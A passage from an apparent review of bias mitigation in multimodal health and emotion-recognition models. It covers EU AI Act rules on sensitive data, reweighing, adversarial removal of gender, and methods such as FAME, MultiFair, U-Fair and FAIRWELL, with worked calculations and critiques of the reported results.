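These conditions complicate the six-step test. If read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving its data to an independent auditor. The auditor might instead have to send in test software and receive only the totals. Deleting the data early makes it harder to repeat the test after the system is updated. Voices and faces are also difficult to anonymise without destroying the cues being tested.

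Article 4a gives a permission, and the European Union states expressly that it creates no duty for the newly included organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have such a duty under another part of the AI Act, but the same regulation postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, which can include medical devices. Providers can already use Article 4a to prepare for this duty.

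In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps that limit. Separate changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed on a position that would allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models, with safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

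## What reduces the leak or its effects?

A developer who finds a performance gap between groups can change the training data, one branch, the fusion step or the final prediction. Some remedies are meant to erase the protected attribute from the model, while others leave it in place and are meant to make errors more equal across groups. None has worked in every study. A newly trained attacker model can often still detect traces of an erased attribute, and some methods that made errors more equal did so partly by missing more of the sick people in one group.

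### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is reweighing, which Kwok and colleagues also tried on EEG. A common rule for the weights compares $n_{ay}$, the number of people of gender $a$ with diagnosis $y$, with the number expected if gender and diagnosis were unrelated:

$$w_{ay} = \frac{n_a\, n_y}{n\, n_{ay}}.$$

The DAIC-WOZ training data that Hu and colleagues used cover 142 people, of whom 79 are men, 43 are depressed and 19 are both. Under this rule, each depressed man would get a weight of 1.26 and each depressed woman 0.80. The weighted rate of depression would then be 30% among both men and women, so gender alone would not help a model predict the diagnosis.

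Haghbin and colleagues tested several remedies in two models that detect cognitive decline from speech, and weighting by frequency gave the most consistent results. It raised the true positive rate for people over 80 by 13 points in SpeechCARE-AGF and from 46.5% to 55.1% in Whisper-LWF-LoRA. Oversampling, which repeats recordings or generates artificial ones, added only four points in SpeechCARE-AGF and made little difference in Whisper-LWF-LoRA. The best remedy for SpeechCARE-AGF combined weighting with voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like another speaker. Haghbin and colleagues think SpeechCARE-AGF's adaptive fusion helps it respond to changes in the data, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate that effect.

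Unlike weighting, sub-sampling discards some people's data. Hu and colleagues kept 19 people from each combination of gender and diagnosis, which excluded 66 of the 142. They also tried mixing, which creates artificial people by blending the voice features of two real people with the same gender and diagnosis. They tested two speech models, STA and NetVLAD, on 24 women and 23 men, with seven depressed people in each group. The counts below follow from the published accuracies and ratios. Each cell gives the result for STA, then NetVLAD.

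| Training data | Depressed women found, of 7 | Depressed men found, of 7 | Healthy women flagged, of 17 | Healthy men flagged, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 4 | 2 / 1 |
| Sub-sampled | 3 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Mixed | 5 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 2 |

Sub-sampling brought the detection rates closer together, but both models missed two more depressed women and found only one more depressed man. With mixing, each model found one more depressed man and no fewer depressed women, but also flagged more healthy men. Hu and colleagues rate mixing poorly because STA's accuracy gap grew from 0.029 to 0.056. That change amounts to one more correct answer among the women and one fewer among the men.

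Balancing the data doesn't necessarily remove bias from a model's representations. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) reports that biases persisted in the representations of a pretrained speech model, Wav2Vec 2.0, after the researchers balanced the data. Wang and colleagues found something similar with photographs. A pretrained model has also learned from other recordings how to represent voices, and the developer's balancing doesn't change those recordings.

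### Removing the attribute from a branch

Gradient reversal is a common form of the adversarial training mentioned earlier. For an emotion model that should hide gender, each training step works as follows:

1. The branch turns a recording into a representation.
2. One classifier predicts the emotion from the representation, and a second, the adversary, predicts the speaker's gender from it.
3. The training program calculates the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect each classifier's error.
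4. The adversary adjusts its own weights to predict gender better.
5. Before the adversary's gradient reaches the branch, the program multiplies it by $-\lambda$. The branch therefore changes in a way that makes gender harder to predict.

With $\theta$ for the branch's weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $L$ for the two errors, the branch's update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{emotion}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{gender}}}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

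Suppose the emotion gradient for one weight is 0.2, the gender gradient is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The combined gradient is only 0.05, because most of the change that would help predict emotion would also help predict gender.

An adversary that performs no better than chance doesn't prove that the representation contains no gender information. The adversary may have failed to adapt to a branch that was changing at the same time. If it labels every man a woman and every woman a man, the representation still reveals gender, because reversing the adversary's answers gives perfect accuracy.

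Jaiswal and Mower Provost therefore trained emotion models with gradient reversal and chose versions whose adversary performed at chance on validation data. They then tested these models with the same kind of separately trained attacker as before. The table gives balanced accuracy for the models that combine audio and words, where guessing would score 0.50 for gender and 0.33 for emotion. The three figures are for models with no adversary, one adversary after fusion, and separate adversaries for audio and words.

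| Dataset and task | Attacker's accuracy for gender | Model's accuracy for emotion |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.70 / 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.68 / 0.66 |
| MuSE, activation | 0.69 / 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.65 / 0.63 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.68 / 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.69 / 0.67 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.64 |

One adversary removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing. The attacker's score of 0.54 on 28 speakers could be due to chance, but it did better than chance in all 16 combinations of dataset, input and task, including those with only audio or only words.

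Using a separate adversary for each modality lowered the attacker's score by at most two points and made no difference for valence on MuSE. It also lowered emotion accuracy by another one or two points. Jaiswal and Mower Provost conclude that controlling each modality separately gives better protection, but the improvement is small given the lost accuracy.

Making the adversary stronger didn't always help. For the audio model on MuSE, raising $\lambda$ from 0.50 to 0.75 lowered the attacker's score from 0.61 to 0.55, but raising it to 1.00 brought the score back to 0.59. Adding a second adversary to hide the speaker's identity also weakened the protection of gender. On the combined models, the gender attacker scored one to three points higher than it had against the gender adversary alone.

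*Fair Cognitive Impairment Detection Through Unlearning* (Nguyen, Cheng and Amiri, 2026) applies gradient reversal to a model that detects mild cognitive impairment from speech, text and images. An adversary tries to recover the patient's sex or language from the fused representation. The paper reports better detection than the best earlier multilingual, multimodal system and much smaller gaps by sex and language on the TAUKADIAL and PREPARE datasets.

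In the PREPARE collection, every Mandarin speaker had mild cognitive impairment, so a model that couldn't recognise the language couldn't use it as a false clue to impairment. The project's code page, *FMD*, lists separate training runs for removing sex and removing language, but none that removes both. Removing both would be a harder test, given the results when the emotion models had to hide two attributes.

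Nguyen and colleagues also argue that unlearning makes the representation more robust. They reached F1 scores of 92.6% on TAUKADIAL and 60.1% on PREPARE, but a model trained on TAUKADIAL scored only 42.3% on PREPARE, and one trained on PREPARE scored 45.5% on TAUKADIAL. Unlearning may have helped with transfer, but these models would still be unreliable on new data.

A developer can also remove the influence of gender after training. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng and colleagues (2025) find the weights in a language model that are associated with gender and switch them off. They report that this works but makes dementia detection slightly worse. Khan and colleagues tried four suppression methods on phone users and found that performance can drop much more when the same movements reveal both the attribute and the answer.

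### Changing how the branches learn together

Four methods change how a multimodal model trains its branches or joins their representations. The table gives one main result for each, before and after the method is applied.

| Method | Data | Compared with | Accuracy | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME | 33,721 intensive care patients, predicting death | Plain averaging of the representations | AUROC 0.93 to 0.94 | Difference in error rates, 6.9 to 4.3 points |
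| MultiFair | 10,000 patients, eye images and clinical notes, detecting glaucoma | CGGM, which balances modalities but ignores groups | AUROC 0.899 to 0.914 | Men's AUROC minus women's, 0.024 to 0.015 |
| U-Fair | DAIC-WOZ interviews, detecting depression | The same method without separate weights by gender | Accuracy 0.82 to 0.80 | Ratio of true positive rates, 1.70 to 1.46 |
| FAIRWELL, version M2 | D-Vlog video diaries, detecting depression | The same detector without FAIRWELL | Accuracy 0.62 to 0.59 | Ratio of true positive rates, 1.91 to 1.19 |

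The improvements look encouraging, but each depends on details of the method or the measure.

**FAME.** Hooman and colleagues use one branch each for demographic data, clinical measurements and clinical notes. After each pass through the training data, FAME measures how unequal each branch's errors are and shifts weight towards the fairer branches. Its measure, EDDI, compares the error rate $e_s$ of each of $k$ subgroups with the overall error rate $e$:

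$$\text{EDDI} = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{s}\left(\frac{e_s - e}{\max(e,\,1-e)}\right)^2}.$$

The weight $w_m$ of branch $m$ then changes by

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m + 0.5\,\big(\max_j \text{EDDI}_j - \text{EDDI}_m\big).$$

FAME adds nothing to the weight of the least fair branch, so that branch's share falls when FAME rescales the weights to add up to one. FAME also includes EDDI in the error that training minimizes.

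FAME computes each branch's error rates from a small classifier that it never trains. The classifier's random weights make its predictions more or less arbitrary, so the error rates are little guide to how a trained classifier would treat the groups. EDDI also makes attributes with many subgroups look fairer. If the error rate of each of $k$ subgroups deviates by the same amount $d$, EDDI is $d/\sqrt{k}$, which is smaller for five insurance types than for four age bands.

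An experiment with parts of the method supports this doubt. With the fairness weights but not the extra feature selection, EDDI was larger than with plain averaging on two of three tasks: 1.66% against 1.39% for predicting death, and 4.96% against 3.11% for mechanical ventilation. The full method improved on plain averaging on all three tasks, so the fairness weights alone can't explain its results.

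In the remaining task, FAME used the first 24 hours of data to predict which patients would stay at least seven days, with an AUROC of 1.00. That score leaves little room for a gap between groups, and it suggests that an input contained the answer, perhaps a clinical note written after those 24 hours.

**MultiFair** (Zubair and colleagues) multiplies each branch's gradient by two factors. One of them, the modality factor, helps branches that are learning slowly. With two branches, each branch's modality factor is 1.2 times the other branch's share of their combined recent improvement in AUROC. If one branch has just improved by 0.03 and the other by 0.01, their modality factors are 0.3 and 0.9.

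The group factor depends on how far each group's AUROC is below the average of all groups:

$$F_g = 1 + \delta\,\frac{\overline{\text{AUROC}} - \text{AUROC}_g}{\tau}.$$

For race in the dataset with two kinds of eye image, $\delta$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.02. If Black patients are 0.02 below the average and Asian and White patients are each 0.01 above it, the factors are 1.6 for Black patients and 0.7 for everyone else. MultiFair averages these factors over the patients in a training batch and applies the average to the whole branch. Black patients make up 15% of this dataset, so the average is about 0.83, and the branch learns more slowly for everyone. Batches with more Black patients get larger steps, but most of the direct pressure towards equality has to come from a separate penalty on the gap.

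In that dataset, MultiFair had a higher AUROC for Black patients than CGGM (0.827 against 0.821) and a smaller gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups. But at the cut-off for diagnosis, its equalised odds difference was 17.0 points, compared with 7.5 for CGGM. A hospital that makes decisions with that cut-off would care more about this difference in error rates between groups than about AUROC.

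Zubair and colleagues rely mainly on AUROC and on an "equity-scaled" version, which divides AUROC by one plus the sum of each group's deviation from the overall AUROC. A more accurate model can therefore score higher even if its performance is less equal across groups. VGG, a plain fused network, had a smaller total deviation by race than MultiFair (0.039 against 0.053) but a lower equity-scaled score (0.779 against 0.820). MultiFair may still be the better choice, since it performed better for all three racial groups.

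**U-Fair.** For their depression detector, Cheong and colleagues learn a separate uncertainty $\sigma$ for each of the eight questionnaire items and each gender. Training minimises the average over the two genders of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{8}\left(\frac{L_t}{\sigma_t^2} + \log \sigma_t\right),$$

where $L_t$ is the error on item $t$ for that gender. A large $\sigma_t$ reduces the weight of an item, and the logarithm stops the model from ignoring every item this way. On E-DAIC, for example, the item on tiredness got a weight of 0.91 for women and 0.60 for men, while the item on concentration got 0.61 for women and 0.89 for men.

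For a fixed error, the expression is smallest when $\sigma_t^2 = 2L_t$, which gives the item a weight of $1/(2L_t)$. U-Fair therefore gives less weight to an item for the gender whose answers it predicts worse. This can stop noisy answers from dominating training, but it can also reduce how much the model learns from the group whose predictions most need to improve.

U-Fair was fairer than the version without gender-specific weights on all four measures in both datasets. On E-DAIC, accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.90 and the ratio of true positive rates moved from 2.31 to 1.00 (equal rates), although the equalised odds ratio was still 5.00. On DAIC-WOZ, a plain model that weighted all eight items equally had a ratio of true positive rates of 0.78, closer to 1 than U-Fair's 1.46.

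U-Fair's effect on accuracy on DAIC-WOZ is uncertain because the comparison model's figures are inconsistent. That model had a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.43. If 30% of the people tested were depressed, as the plain model's results imply, the comparison model's accuracy would be about 0.37, not the published 0.82. U-Fair may therefore have improved accuracy considerably instead of lowering it by two points.

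### Aligning the modalities

FAIRWELL (Cheong and colleagues) adapts VICReg, a method for learning representations without labels. Training aims to bring the representations of two modalities closer together, keep each number in a representation from becoming the same for everyone, and reduce correlations between those numbers.

FAIRWELL has four versions. M1 aligns two modalities from the same person, such as a voice and a face. M2 also aligns modalities from different people, and M3 does so only for people with the same diagnosis. M4 alternates between M2 and M3.

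None of these aims refers to gender. Reducing correlations within a representation does not necessarily make it independent of gender, since a single number could still encode gender. M1 could even preserve gender, because it rewards information that the voice and the face share. It is clearer why M3 might work, since it brings the representations of men and women with the same diagnosis closer together. Probing each version for gender would show whether any of them reduces leakage.

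M2 lowered accuracy by three points on D-Vlog and by four on MODMA, from 0.71 to 0.67. M1 had the highest combined fairness score on MODMA, but its accuracy was only 0.59, compared with 0.55 for labeling everyone healthy. For the third test, the researchers split tables of measurements from MIMIC into two halves to imitate two modalities. M2's combined score on this test was 0.95, barely above the 0.94 of an existing method.

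On D-Vlog, M1 had an accuracy of 0.58, an F1 of 0.73 and a statistical parity ratio of 1.00. A model that labeled every vlog as depressed would get exactly these results, because 58% of the vlogs have that label. Such a model would also have equal true positive rates for men and women, but the paper lists a ratio of 2.21 between those rates for M1.

That ratio reflects the suspicious constant factor of about 2.2 between the two measures on D-Vlog. Three models lack this factor, including M2 and M3, which have the best combined scores on D-Vlog. If the same factor applied to them, their combined scores would fall from 0.86 and 0.82 to about 0.75 and 0.70, close to the 0.73 of the best competing method.

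The combined score has a flaw of its own. It starts with the average distance of the four fairness ratios $F_i$ from 1, and then takes

$$\text{score} = \left|\,1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|F_i - 1|\,\right|.$$

A perfectly fair model scores 1, and the score falls to 0 as the average deviation grows to 1. Above 1, the score rises again because it is an absolute value, so a model with an average deviation of 2 would also score 1. The table shows the effect on D-Vlog, where CoMM, FOCAL and DeCUR are existing methods for training multimodal representations.

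| Model | Average deviation | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| FAIRWELL, M2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| CoMM with M1 added | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| CoMM | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| DeCUR | 2.10 | 0.06 |

CoMM deviates more than FOCAL but gets a much better score. Adding M1 to CoMM halves the deviation, yet the score falls from 0.47 to 0.25. DeCUR's published score doesn't match the formula's result, which would be 1.10, better than perfect fairness.

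The flaw mostly makes FAIRWELL's competitors look better than they are, so it doesn't explain FAIRWELL's lead. Publishing the average deviation from 1 would avoid the problem, but it would still treat the two groups differently. A ratio of 0 has a deviation of 1, but swapping the groups makes the deviation infinite.

### Correcting the final prediction

A developer can leave the model alone and set a different cut-off for each group, which made errors more equal in the remote interview studies but sometimes ruined accuracy. Hu and colleagues correct the score instead. They train two networks together: one predicts depression from gender alone, and the other uses the voice and gender. When the model assesses a new person, it estimates what it would have predicted from gender without the voice, and subtracts that:

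$$\text{corrected score} = \log \sigma(g + v) - \log \sigma(g + c).$$

Here $g$ is the gender network's score, $v$ is the voice network's score, $c$ is a learned constant that stands in for a missing voice, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The model calculates this value for "depressed" and "not depressed" and chooses the label with the higher value.

In this method, the voice network still receives gender, because Hu and colleagues want to keep any differences in how depression affects men's and women's voices and remove only the shortcut from gender straight to the diagnosis. The subtraction removes this shortcut only approximately. When both sums are very negative, $\log\sigma(x)$ is close to $x$ and $g$ cancels out, but otherwise part of $g$ remains.

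On the 47 test interviews, the correction changed the results as follows.

| Model | Depressed women found, of 7 | Depressed men found, of 7 | Healthy women flagged, of 17 | Healthy men flagged, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | 5 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 6 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| NetVLAD | 6 to 5 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 2 | 1 to 3 |

Overall accuracy rose from 0.681 to 0.702 for STA and from 0.809 to 0.830 for NetVLAD, a difference of one person for each model. Healthy women received fewer false alarms, but the correction reversed the gap in detection, so both models now found fewer depressed women than depressed men. The ratio of the share of women flagged to the share of men flagged fell below 1, the value for equal shares, dropping from 2.64 to 0.72 for STA and from 1.92 to 0.75 for NetVLAD.

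The test set suits this kind of correction unusually well because depression was about equally common in the women and men tested. In a clinic where more women than men are depressed, the same correction could miss even more depressed women. With only seven depressed people in each group, the study is too small to show whether the loss for women would recur.

### Should a model forget the attribute at all?

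Jaiswal and Mower Provost want to make gender unrecoverable partly to protect speakers from eavesdroppers. Equal error rates in recognising emotion wouldn't give speakers that protection. Nguyen and colleagues focus on prediction and treat sex and language as irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Removing demographic information can also protect people from biased labels, as the results from the synthetic CVs and the deliberately mislabelled medical images suggest. The attacker experiment weakens this argument in practice, because a model might still use whatever traces remain.

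The opposing view is that sex and age can be medically informative, so developers should use them where they help and aim for equal error rates. When Hooman and colleagues compared models with and without demographic data, the model without it had a lower AUROC than plain fusion for predicting death (0.90 against 0.93) and ventilation (0.78 against 0.83), but its error rates were more equal. They conclude that limiting the influence of demographic data works better than excluding it. However, deleting the demographic fields is a weaker step than erasing the attribute, because proxies remain.

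In emotion recognition, by contrast, one adversary lowered accuracy by at most two points in Jaiswal and Mower Provost's combined models. Accuracy rose in their words-only models, for instance from 0.52 to 0.56 for activation on IEMOCAP. Gender seems to add little to emotion recognition, while demographic data helped predict some hospital outcomes, so the case for removing demographic information depends on the task.

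Completely removing demographic information also conflicts mathematically with equal error rates when a condition is more common in one group. If a representation contains no information about sex, a model that relies on it must flag the same share of women and men (statistical parity). Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men are depressed, and the model flags 30% of each. Even if it ranks everyone perfectly within each sex, it finds only 75% of the depressed women, while it finds all the depressed men and also flags 12.5% of the healthy men.

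Some evidence suggests that trying to remove demographic information harms one group more than another in practice. On MSP-Improv, a collection of acted conversations, gradient reversal lowered an audio model's accuracy in predicting activation from 0.65 to 0.64 for men and from 0.62 to 0.57 for women. Jaiswal and Mower Provost found no consistent pattern across datasets and advise checking each group's accuracy after removal.

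Hooman and colleagues also tested adversarial removal on hospital data. With removal, error rates differed between groups by 9.9 points for death, 5.7 for long stays and 15.7 for ventilation. With plain averaging, the differences were smaller, at 6.9, 4.0 and 6.9 points. The two models may differ in ways other than the adversary, but removal didn't guarantee equal error rates.

A developer could reduce the conflict by removing information about sex only among people with the same diagnosis, training one adversary on depressed people and another on healthy people. If neither group's representations revealed sex, the true and false positive rates would be equal for men and women, and the model could still reflect a real difference in how common depression is. Someone could still use the representations to predict a person's diagnosis and guess their sex from it, so this would not satisfy a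 strict demand for privacy.

Equal error rates also have weaknesses as a target. They depend on correct labels, as conditional removal does, and narrowing the error gap for one attribute can widen it for another. In SpeechCARE-AGF, for example, reweighing helped people over 80 but widened the gap between women and men.
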